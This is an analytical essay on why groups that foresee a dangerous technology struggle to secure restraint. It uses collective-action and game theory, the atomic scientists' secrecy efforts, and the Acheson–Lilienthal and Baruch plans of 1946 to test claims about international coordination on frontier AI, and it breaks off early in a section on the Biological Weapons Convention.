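# Foreseeing a dangerous technology without the means to control it: coordination problems from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

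## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Since 1939, small groups have several times recognised that a technology was dangerous before any government or international body had an agreed way to restrain it. Physicists foresaw the atomic bomb. Chemists worked out that a family of refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, and molecular biologists worried about the organisms they were learning to alter. Today many employees and heads of AI companies warn that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may soon exceed anyone's ability to control it. Groups like these are elites in the narrow sense that they have early knowledge of a technology or power over it, whether as scientists, company heads or senior officials.

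Only some of these elites got the restraint they wanted. One explanation is that an elite cannot halt a danger, however clearly its members see it, unless the parties who would have to hold back share a language for describing the danger and have institutions that can check and enforce restraint. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a version of this claim in July 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* paraphrases them as arguing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

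The claim involves four requirements beyond recognising the danger. Common knowledge of the danger means that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, knows that they know this, and so on. A shared measure is an agreed definition, unit or threshold by which all parties can tell what is dangerous and forbidden. A cap on tonnes of a named chemical provides one, unlike a promise to avoid "reckless research". Verification is checking whether parties do what they agreed to do. Enforcement is imposing consequences that outweigh the gains from a breach. Parties can meet some of these requirements without the others. For example, a treaty can define a weapon precisely but provide no inspectors, and inspectors can catch a violator whom nobody is willing to punish.

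For each historical case, we therefore need to ask which of the four the parties had, and when. Because the claim is about what is necessary, an elite that succeeded without verification is a counterexample, unless the restraint was short-lived or there was little demand for the technology. A failure without verification fits the claim but is weaker evidence, because it may have had another cause, such as a war or a change of government.

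### Why a common interest is not enough

The underlying difficulty is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that sharing an interest does not necessarily lead people to act on it, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed. If a group achieves its aim, every member benefits, even those who did nothing. In a large group, one member's effort also makes almost no difference to whether the group succeeds, so a rational, self-interested member leaves the work to others. Restraint with a dangerous technology has the same structure, because if others' restraint prevents a catastrophe, a party that never slowed down escapes it too.

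Olson added that the result holds even when the members agree unanimously on the common good and how to reach it. If he is right, persuading people of the danger, which is where elites usually put their effort, would not remove the main obstacle.

In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson names two ways out. One is "selective incentives", which are rewards only for members who contribute or punishments only for those who do not. Labour unions use them when they make membership a condition of employment. The other is small numbers. Suppose an action costs whoever takes it $2 and brings the group $10, shared equally. A member of a group of two gets back $5 and gains by acting alone, but a member of a group of ten gets back only $1 and loses. Small groups can also bargain, because each member notices what the others do. Even so, Olson expected most small groups to do less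 than would be best for the group, with the member who has most at stake bearing a disproportionate share of the burden.

This matters for the claim because often only a few parties control a new technology. Only a handful of states could have built an atomic bomb in the 1940s, and only a handful of companies train frontier AI models now. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers whether powerful states might form what Olson called a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever the others do. It also warns that great powers may intensify the race if they make decisions separately.

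*The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin, gives the best-known illustration of the problem. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain from it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails, even if they all see the ruin coming. Hardin concluded that appeals to conscience would not save the pasture and that the herders needed either private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Many readers took this to mean that a government had to impose the rules from outside.

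The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real commons and found many that had not failed. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes irrigation systems, pastures, forests and fisheries that their users had governed for generations without a central authority running them. Ostrom's colleagues found similar results when they compared fisheries and irrigation systems. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, none worked under government management, and 33 had their own informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran, 18 performed well, a higher rate than among the government-run systems.

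Ostrom's finding is the first serious challenge to the claim, at least if "institutions that can check and enforce" means a state or a world authority, but it challenges the four conditions much less. In the long-lived commons, it was clear what the resource included and who was entitled to use it. The users helped make the rules and appointed monitors who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. The irrigators had set up a shared measure, verification and enforcement themselves. Ostrom and colleagues found that the pessimistic predictions held up fairly well where people did not know one another and could not communicate well enough to develop agreements and sanctions.

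It is uncertain how far the finding applies to dangerous technologies. Farmers can see a neighbour's open sluice gate, but a weapons laboratory or a training run is easier to hide. Light penalties for first offences make no sense if one violation could be a catastrophe. Several of Ostrom's communities had centuries to adjust their rules. The communities also did better when a government at least recognised their right to make rules, but sovereign states have no comparable authority above them. States have to rely on what theorists call self-enforcing agreements, treaties that each party finds worth joining and keeping without a higher authority to compel it.

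### Two games with almost the same numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the strategic structure of Olson's argument as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The two-player version is enough to show what each of the four conditions does. Each of two rivals can either restrain itself or race to develop a dangerous technology. The payoffs below are scores for how good each outcome is for a player, with everything counted, including fear of disaster. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a player the higher payoff whatever the other does. In an assurance game, restraint gives the higher payoff if the other player is also restrained, and racing does if the other races.

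| Own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, in either game | 3 | 0 |
| Racing, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Racing, in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint brings 3*p* on average, and racing brings 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Trust between the two sides makes no difference, because even a player certain of the rival's restraint does better by racing. Both sides race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint.

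If the 4 is lowered to 2, winning the race alone becomes worse than a joint halt. Restraint still brings 3*p*, but racing now brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, or when *p* is at least one half. A player who thinks the rival is 60 percent likely to hold back expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, and so holds back. At 40 percent, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, and the same player races. The technology is the same in both cases. Both sides fear it equally and would rather stop, but they may still race because each doubts that the other will stop.

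The assurance game is a coordination problem in which parties would gain by acting together, but each needs assurance about what the others will do. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) similarly distinguishes AI problems in which individual and collective interests mostly align from competitive races in which they diverge. Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas are easy to confuse. When AI company employees said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, Axios reported the situation as a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But the employees' claim fits either game, because a party that holds back alone gets 0 in both. Telling the games apart requires knowing whether a company or country would still want to race if it were sure that the others had stopped.

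Enforcement can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Suppose a treaty imposes a fine of 2 on a party that races while the other complies. If inspectors always catch the cheat, the payoff from cheating drops from 4 to 2, as in the table's last row. If they catch it half the time, the expected fine is 1, and cheating yields 3, the same as restraint. At any lower chance of detection, cheating yields more than restraint, so whether the fine deters cheating depends on verification. Even with perfect inspection, this fine leaves the parties in an assurance game, where each still needs to believe that the other will comply.

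Fear of the technology can also change the incentives to race. Suppose that any race, by one side or both, does additional harm *d* to everybody. In the assurance game, the probability needed for restraint then drops from 1/2 to 1/(2 + *d*), which is one third when *d* is 1 and one tenth when *d* is 8. In the prisoner's dilemma, a *d* greater than 1 creates an assurance game, with restraint worthwhile once *p* reaches 1/*d*. An elite that convinces both sides that the danger is very large therefore makes restraint much easier to achieve, and the strongest version of the claim, that recognition by itself changes nothing, is wrong in this model. But the two sides may judge the danger differently. If one government in the prisoner's dilemma puts *d* at 3 and the other at one half, the first would stop given modest assurance and the second would race regardless, though both can sincerely call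 the technology dangerous. A shared measure of the danger helps to expose such a disagreement before either side relies on the other's restraint.

### Why private agreement is weaker than common knowledge

In the assurance game, it may not be enough for the two rivals to tell each other quietly that they would prefer to stop. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), explains what is missing. It begins with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Each sees the other's mud, so each already knows that at least one child is muddy. Their father announces this fact to the whole group anyway and asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both answer no. He asks again, and both answer yes, because Alice reasons that if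 she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy, and Bob reasons the same way about her.

The father told the children only what each of them already knew, but without his announcement they would have kept answering no forever. Telling each child in secret would not have helped, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew. For the same reason, public warnings and open declarations can change what people do even when everyone concerned already privately believes the content.

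Common knowledge is hard to create when messages may be lost. In the problem of the two generals, two divisions of an army camp on opposite hills above an enemy, and they win if they attack together but a division that attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may not get through. General A sends word to attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm it, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. If some number were enough, the sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. The other general would then have to attack even if it had been lost, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. The last message would therefore be unnecessary. The same reasoning eliminates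 each earlier message, until B would have to attack without ever having heard of the plan. Each delivered message adds one layer of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers.

The generals demand certainty, however, while a player in the assurance game needs only even odds. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that a similar failure can occur among players who only weigh probabilities, and its argument applies to the payoffs above. Suppose the technology is dangerous only in some circumstances, that only A finds out when it is, and that both do best to race when it is not. When it is dangerous, A's computer notifies B's, B's confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. If B hears nothing, B assumes that the technology is probably not dangerous, and races. If A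 gets no confirmation, either the original notice was lost (1 percent) or it arrived and B's reply was lost (0.99 percent). The first is slightly more likely, so A puts the chance that B has heard at about 49.7 percent, just below even odds, and races. If B receives the notice but nothing after it, B faces the same odds about A and races too. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so two parties who have exchanged a hundred of them still fail to stop.

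This result is sensitive to the extra shared cost *d*. If *d* were 1, restraint would be worthwhile at a probability of one in three, so 49.7 percent would be more than enough and A could hold back on first learning of the danger. Common knowledge matters most when the loss from stopping alone is large compared with the gain from stopping together. Theorists disagree about how strictly coordination requires it. Morris and Shin (1996) conclude that common knowledge is necessary for perfect coordination, but in some models the generals coordinate rationally without commonly believing that they will. Halpern and Moses show that strict common knowledge is unattainable in practical communication networks, though weaker forms are often attainable. For governments and companies, the practical equivalent is an event that all of them witness together, such as a public signing or an inspection report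 that everyone receives at once. Separate meetings are a poor substitute. *Faulty Communication*, a follow-up to Rubinstein's paper, shows that coordination still breaks down among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

### What experts can supply, and when

Elites can influence governments through expert networks as well as through letters and speeches. In a 1992 essay, the political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members must also share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Haas argued that governments facing a complicated, unfamiliar problem turn to these experts because they are unsure where their own interests lie. The experts then shape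 how officials define the problem, and their influence lasts longer if some of them take posts inside ministries and international agencies.

In terms of the two games, an epistemic community can change the payoffs that governments believe they face. If experts in rival countries give the same account of the danger, officials on both sides may stop seeing a solitary win as worth 4. The community may also write the shared measure, since its members already agree on what to count and how. Haas's idea therefore challenges the harsher versions of the claim, because it holds that a small group with no power of its own can influence states. But the group must still work through officials and agencies, and expert agreement alone does not get inspectors into laboratories. Governments can also promote the experts whose advice suits them.

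Timing is a separate obstacle. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control only before anyone knows what harm it will do. Early on, the technology is still changing and its effects have not appeared, so regulators have little basis for choosing a rule. By the time the effects are plain, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist restrictions. Elites who claim to see the harm early could help regulators act while control is still easy. But a minority's warning is weaker than the knowledge regulators need to act, particularly when other experts dispute it and nobody has yet suffered the harm.

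Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that four decades of environmental and safety regulation refute the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. New technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms, so regulators who understand a pollutant can limit it even if the factory emitting it is new. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to understand, since their worst accidents are rare and have complex causes. Parson still counts both as successes, because the risks are concentrated in facilities run by competent organisations, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and almost everyone accepts the need for control. He also finds risks from scientific research easier to manage than risks from technology already in use. The difficult cases include newly discovered mechanisms of harm, dangers that depend heavily on how people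 and governments respond to an innovation, and capabilities so diffuse and poorly defined that regulators struggle to specify what they want to control.

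## The atomic scientists and the plan for international control, 1939–1946

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, releasing a great deal of energy. Whether this process, called fission, could power a bomb depended on how many new neutrons each split released, which nobody had yet measured. If there were enough, they could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and the energy would multiply. Very few laboratories were trying to measure this, so a small number of people had a chance to act before any government took an interest.

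One of them, Leo Szilard, was a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and now lived in New York. The historian Spencer Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard had feared a chain reaction for more than five years. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had expected this response, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". This is the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described 45 years later.

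### Why one refusal ended the secrecy campaign

Szilard first had to persuade Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee who led the fission work at Columbia University. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. They had no agreed standard for how likely a disaster had to be before scientists should change their behaviour.

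In March 1939 two groups at Columbia found that fission releases neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay printing them. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Fermi wanted to publish them but agreed to accept the majority's view.

By then a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot, later known as Joliot-Curie, had published the same discovery in *Nature*. Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February about possible restrictions, but he had promised only to cable if the Americans decided on anything, and no cable had come. On 4 February, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. One of Joliot's collaborators later recalled that the Paris group had assumed the Americans had dropped the idea.

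The average number of neutrons released per fission was still unpublished, so Szilard's circle tried again. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist in the group, cabled Paris with a more careful scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. The scheme had a selective incentive of the kind Olson described. Szilard argued that Joliot would eventually have to join, because otherwise the Americans would know his results without his knowing theirs.

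Joliot's group refused within a week or so. Weart finds several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. A misleading American press report also convinced them that the Washington laboratory had already announced the discovery. Joliot explained the refusal himself in a letter to Szilard dated 19 April. He accepted an agreement in principle, but said it had to cover every laboratory capable of doing the work to be effective.

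That condition explains why one refusal was enough. In Hardin's pasture, one more greedy herder does a little more damage, but the others' restraint still preserves some grass. If one capable laboratory publishes a secret, however, everybody has it, including Germany, and the laboratories that stay silent lose the credit for their work and protect nothing. Fermi drew this conclusion as soon as he heard of the first French paper, and George Pegram, the dean who had the final say at Columbia, eventually agreed that the Americans should publish. Szilard later claimed that Pegram decided on a false premise. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and inferred that they had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

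It is hard to tell which of the two games Joliot was playing. His letter describes an assurance game, in which he would have held back if he had trusted everyone else to do the same. But his group also stood to gain credit and funding by publishing first, which would have tempted them to publish even if everyone else had kept quiet.

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

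### A censorship committee that worked

A year later, American physicists did manage to keep their results to themselves. Szilard began by withholding his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuading a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The government's uranium committee did little to help, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

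In the spring of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged, through the National Research Council, for journals to hold back sensitive papers on fission. He asked editors to send him any fission paper that might be sensitive. His committee circulated the papers among its members by post and told the editors which ones to withhold. Authors could expect their papers to be published eventually with the original date, so they would not lose credit. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. It was still nominally in force in June 1945.

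Breit's committee succeeded partly because it needed far less trust. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors, who checked compliance as part of their ordinary work, so the committee did not have to wonder what each laboratory was doing. A scientist who ignored the committee would have had trouble finding a journal. Breit wrote as German troops were defeating France, and scientists who would have refused six months earlier now agreed. But the system came late, and in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium, because the scientists who wrote it had not seen the connection with bombs.

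Keeping results secret probably hindered German reactor research. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Pegram asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

Breit's committee is thus a partial counterexample to the claim that restraint needs strong institutions. Physicists with no legal powers decided which papers were dangerous and had a reliable way of catching them. But they restrained only publication, and they did so to deny Germany a weapon. Secrecy within one country fitted well with a race between countries, and Szilard was meanwhile using a letter from Albert Einstein to urge President Franklin Roosevelt to support American research on uranium.

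### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the Americans and British were well on the way to a bomb. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt in July 1944. He argued in the memorandum that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. He said that other countries would learn to build one, probably by easier methods, and that the wartime allies could prevent a secret competition only by opening their industrial and military work to one another. He believed no state would do that without a guarantee of common security in return.

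Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to raise international control with the Soviet Union while the three were still allies and before the bomb was ready. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a later approach might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept. He also thought that the allies could test one another's sincerity only by discussing what each was prepared to concede. He was optimistic about verification because making bomb material required such distinctive industrial efforts that inspectors with a right of access could find them. He left most of the practical arrangements to later experts. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these early efforts, note that he gave no details of the stages, the inspections or the disposal of existing weapons.

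Bohr had better access to leaders than most scientists, but he achieved little with it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, described Bohr's efforts in lectures later printed in The New York Review of Books. Prime Minister Winston Churchill spent much of his meeting with Bohr bickering with his own scientific adviser, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Roosevelt had a long talk with Bohr in August 1944, which left Bohr greatly encouraged.

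A month later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and turned Bohr down. Their short agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which used the project's British code name, rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project with a view to international control. It also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private approach to Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, before any public announcement. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), by the science administrator Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt professed days after the meeting not to know what Bohr's intermediary, Justice Felix Frankfurter, had been talking about. A further note, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), records that Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, both saw little danger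 of Bohr being indiscreet.

Secrecy also kept the decision from Americans who would have to act on it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, responsible officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill enclosed a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Scientists inside the project were reaching conclusions like Bohr's. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. The committee predicted an arms race that would begin in earnest as soon as the United States revealed the bomb. It argued that the American lead would give protection for only a few years, because other countries already knew the basic science and the United States could not corner the world's uranium. The committee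 advised demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required. Bush and his colleague James Conant had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Good forecasts did not give the scientists influence over the timing. Szilard organised a petition to the new president, Harry Truman, that summer, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August and it never reached Truman. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised talking to the allies before a firm decision to use the bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin in passing that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Soviet spies had already passed on information from the project, so Stalin probably learned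 little from the remark. It also fell well short of creating common knowledge, because neither leader acknowledged a shared danger or asked what the other would do about it.

### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made the danger public. Scientists formed groups to campaign for international control, and the idea quickly gained official support. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. The State Department needed a proposal to take to the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, asked a group of consultants to write one. Oppenheimer led the consultants, and their proposal, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, appeared in March 1946.

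The consultants believed that inspection alone would not be enough, because the fuel for a power station and the explosive for a bomb come from the same mines and much of the same equipment. An inspector who found a national uranium plant would have to judge its owners' intentions, and they would always say it was for electricity. The report therefore proposed barring nations from running such plants. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and every activity that could lead to a weapon, including mining, refining and the production of bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and do research with fuel supplied by the authority, under its licence and inspection.

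This would have made violations much easier to recognise. Only the authority would have had a legitimate reason to mine uranium or make bomb material, so any national plant would have been a warning, whatever its owners said about it. The consultants had devised a shared measure that did not depend on anyone's motives. The authority would also have done its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff understood what to look for.

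The consultants wanted a largely self-enforcing agreement, in which early warning and a balance of facilities would leave states little to gain from a breach. The authority would spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance". If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and nobody would gain a decisive lead. A Los Alamos National Laboratory page describes the report as relying on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

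The plan also had a technical flaw. The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on their belief that the authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Experts at the time thought this was possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it is not. Bohr had a separate objection, that the report put too little weight on ending secrecy of every kind.

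### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He opened his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946 by announcing "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

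The Baruch Plan kept the international authority but left mining and refining to private industry under the authority's supervision. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," possibly including atomic attack. The plan also removed the United Nations Security Council veto on atomic matters, which the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members could otherwise have used to block action against themselves. Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources.

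The veto dominated the public argument, although it probably mattered less than either side suggested. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both thought Baruch was wrong to concentrate on it. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Removing the veto would have made punishment lawful without making any country more willing to fight the Soviet Union.

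Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June. All parties would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. One United Nations committee would organise exchanges of scientific information and another would oversee compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto would remain. The plan was clear about what it banned, but its verification was weak and it left enforcement to the likely violators. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think that the Soviet government proposed it mainly for propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it.

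In December 1946 the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto because the plan could not control the Soviet Union unless it took part. The American and Soviet bomb programmes had continued throughout the talks.

### Who would give up what first

Two governments that both wanted a world without atomic bombs would still have had to agree on the order of the steps to get there, and any order would have put one of them at risk before the other. The United States had bombs, factories and know-how, while the Soviet Union had a large army and a secret research programme. The table lists the main steps in the two plans and the risks that each side saw or had reason to fear.

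| Step | Risk to the United States | Risk to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American order, 1: survey of Soviet resources | Small, since it keeps its bombs and can still withdraw | Reveals mines and plants that an enemy could bomb, and gets no equivalent information back |
| American order, 2: the authority takes over dangerous plants and states share knowledge | Shared knowledge could speed up a Soviet bomb | Foreign officials work inside the country while the Americans may still be making bombs |
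| American order, 3: the United States gives up its bombs | Loses its counterweight to the Soviet army, and a single hidden plant becomes very dangerous | The Americans may have withdrawn before reaching this step |
| Soviet order, 1: all states destroy their bombs within three months | Loses its advantage before it knows what the Soviet Union is building | Small, since it has no bombs to destroy |
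| Soviet order, 2: a committee under the Security Council watches over compliance | A veto could block action against a violator | Small, since it holds a veto |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's opening survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have collected the information and then stopped. Wallace made the same complaint at the time, arguing that the Soviet Union had only its scientific progress and its uranium to bargain with, and would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to proceed. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

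The assurance game shows how much it matters which side acts first. With the earlier payoffs, each side holds back if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the side going first has exposed its mines and laboratories, so that a betrayal leaves it at −3 instead of 0, it needs to be at least 80 percent sure that the other side will hold back. If the side going last keeps its bombs until it has seen the other comply, a betrayal leaves it no worse off than an ordinary race, at 1, so it can join with almost no trust. The American government can therefore think a treaty generous while the Soviet government thinks it reckless, even if both fear the bomb equally.

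Officials looked for ways around this. Bush's plan of November 1945 began with open scientific exchange, moved on to inspection and ended with the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete. Smaller steps reduce what each side can lose at once, but some of the concessions could not be divided or reversed. A government that has shown a foreign inspector where its uranium is cannot make the location secret again, whereas a country that dismantles a bomb still knows how to build another. The two sides also disagreed about how much each step was worth, so they had no shared way to balance one against another.

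### Why the negotiations failed

One explanation for the failure is that the world lacked the necessary institutions. The commission could debate proposals but could not inspect a factory, and only war could have compelled a great power to comply. Transferring power to an international authority would also have left one side or the other exposed for years. But the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had already described such an institution in detail, and the United States government had adopted a version of it. The negotiators failed because they could not agree on one that both governments would allow to operate on their territory, partly because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed Soviet defences to them.

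Another explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think that he committed himself fully after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. Four decades later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which leaves some doubt about the first claim. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, he was in a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance would have helped. If he wanted one because he expected them to keep theirs, a credible American offer might have mattered. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so it is difficult to choose between these readings.

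There is also good evidence that the American terms protected an American lead. Baruch's order of steps did so, whatever he intended, and one historian has called the plan an obvious propaganda ploy. Many officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and as a source of diplomatic leverage. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years, which gave them less reason to make concessions for an agreement to stop an arms race. Groves thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor, and much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that good security could protect. Scientists repeatedly explained that no such secret existed, with little effect. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

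Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have changed the result and think that success needed very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a Soviet leadership willing to accept a junior role. This fits the evidence better than any single explanation. It also weakens the case as evidence that elites fail for lack of institutions, because better-designed institutions would probably still have depended on the same two governments. The main uncertainty is whether an earlier approach to the Soviet Union would have worked. Nobody tried the one Bohr wanted in 1944, before Stalin had fully committed to the bomb and before the quarrels of 1946.

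Some Americans proposed using force to supply the missing enforcement. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on its nuclear facilities. The public did not want another major war, and officials were so confident of the American lead that many opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947. By 1959 the two countries together held more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

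## The ban on biological weapons without inspection

The American and Soviet governments could not agree on inspection in 1946, and the Baruch Plan failed. In 1972 both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons made from disease-causing organisms or the poisons that organisms make. They left inspection out of the treaty, so its members have a common rule but no means of checking who obeys it.

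### Why the United States stopped first

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the country's chemical and biological programmes. According to the document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped the two programmes together. Treating them separately allowed the government to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

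Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been a colleague of Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. According to the National Security Archive, Meselson gave Kissinger studies showing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use, while the Vietnam War was feeding public criticism of the programme. Germs take days to disable an enemy, and a change in the wind can carry them to the wrong people. Meselson also argued that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

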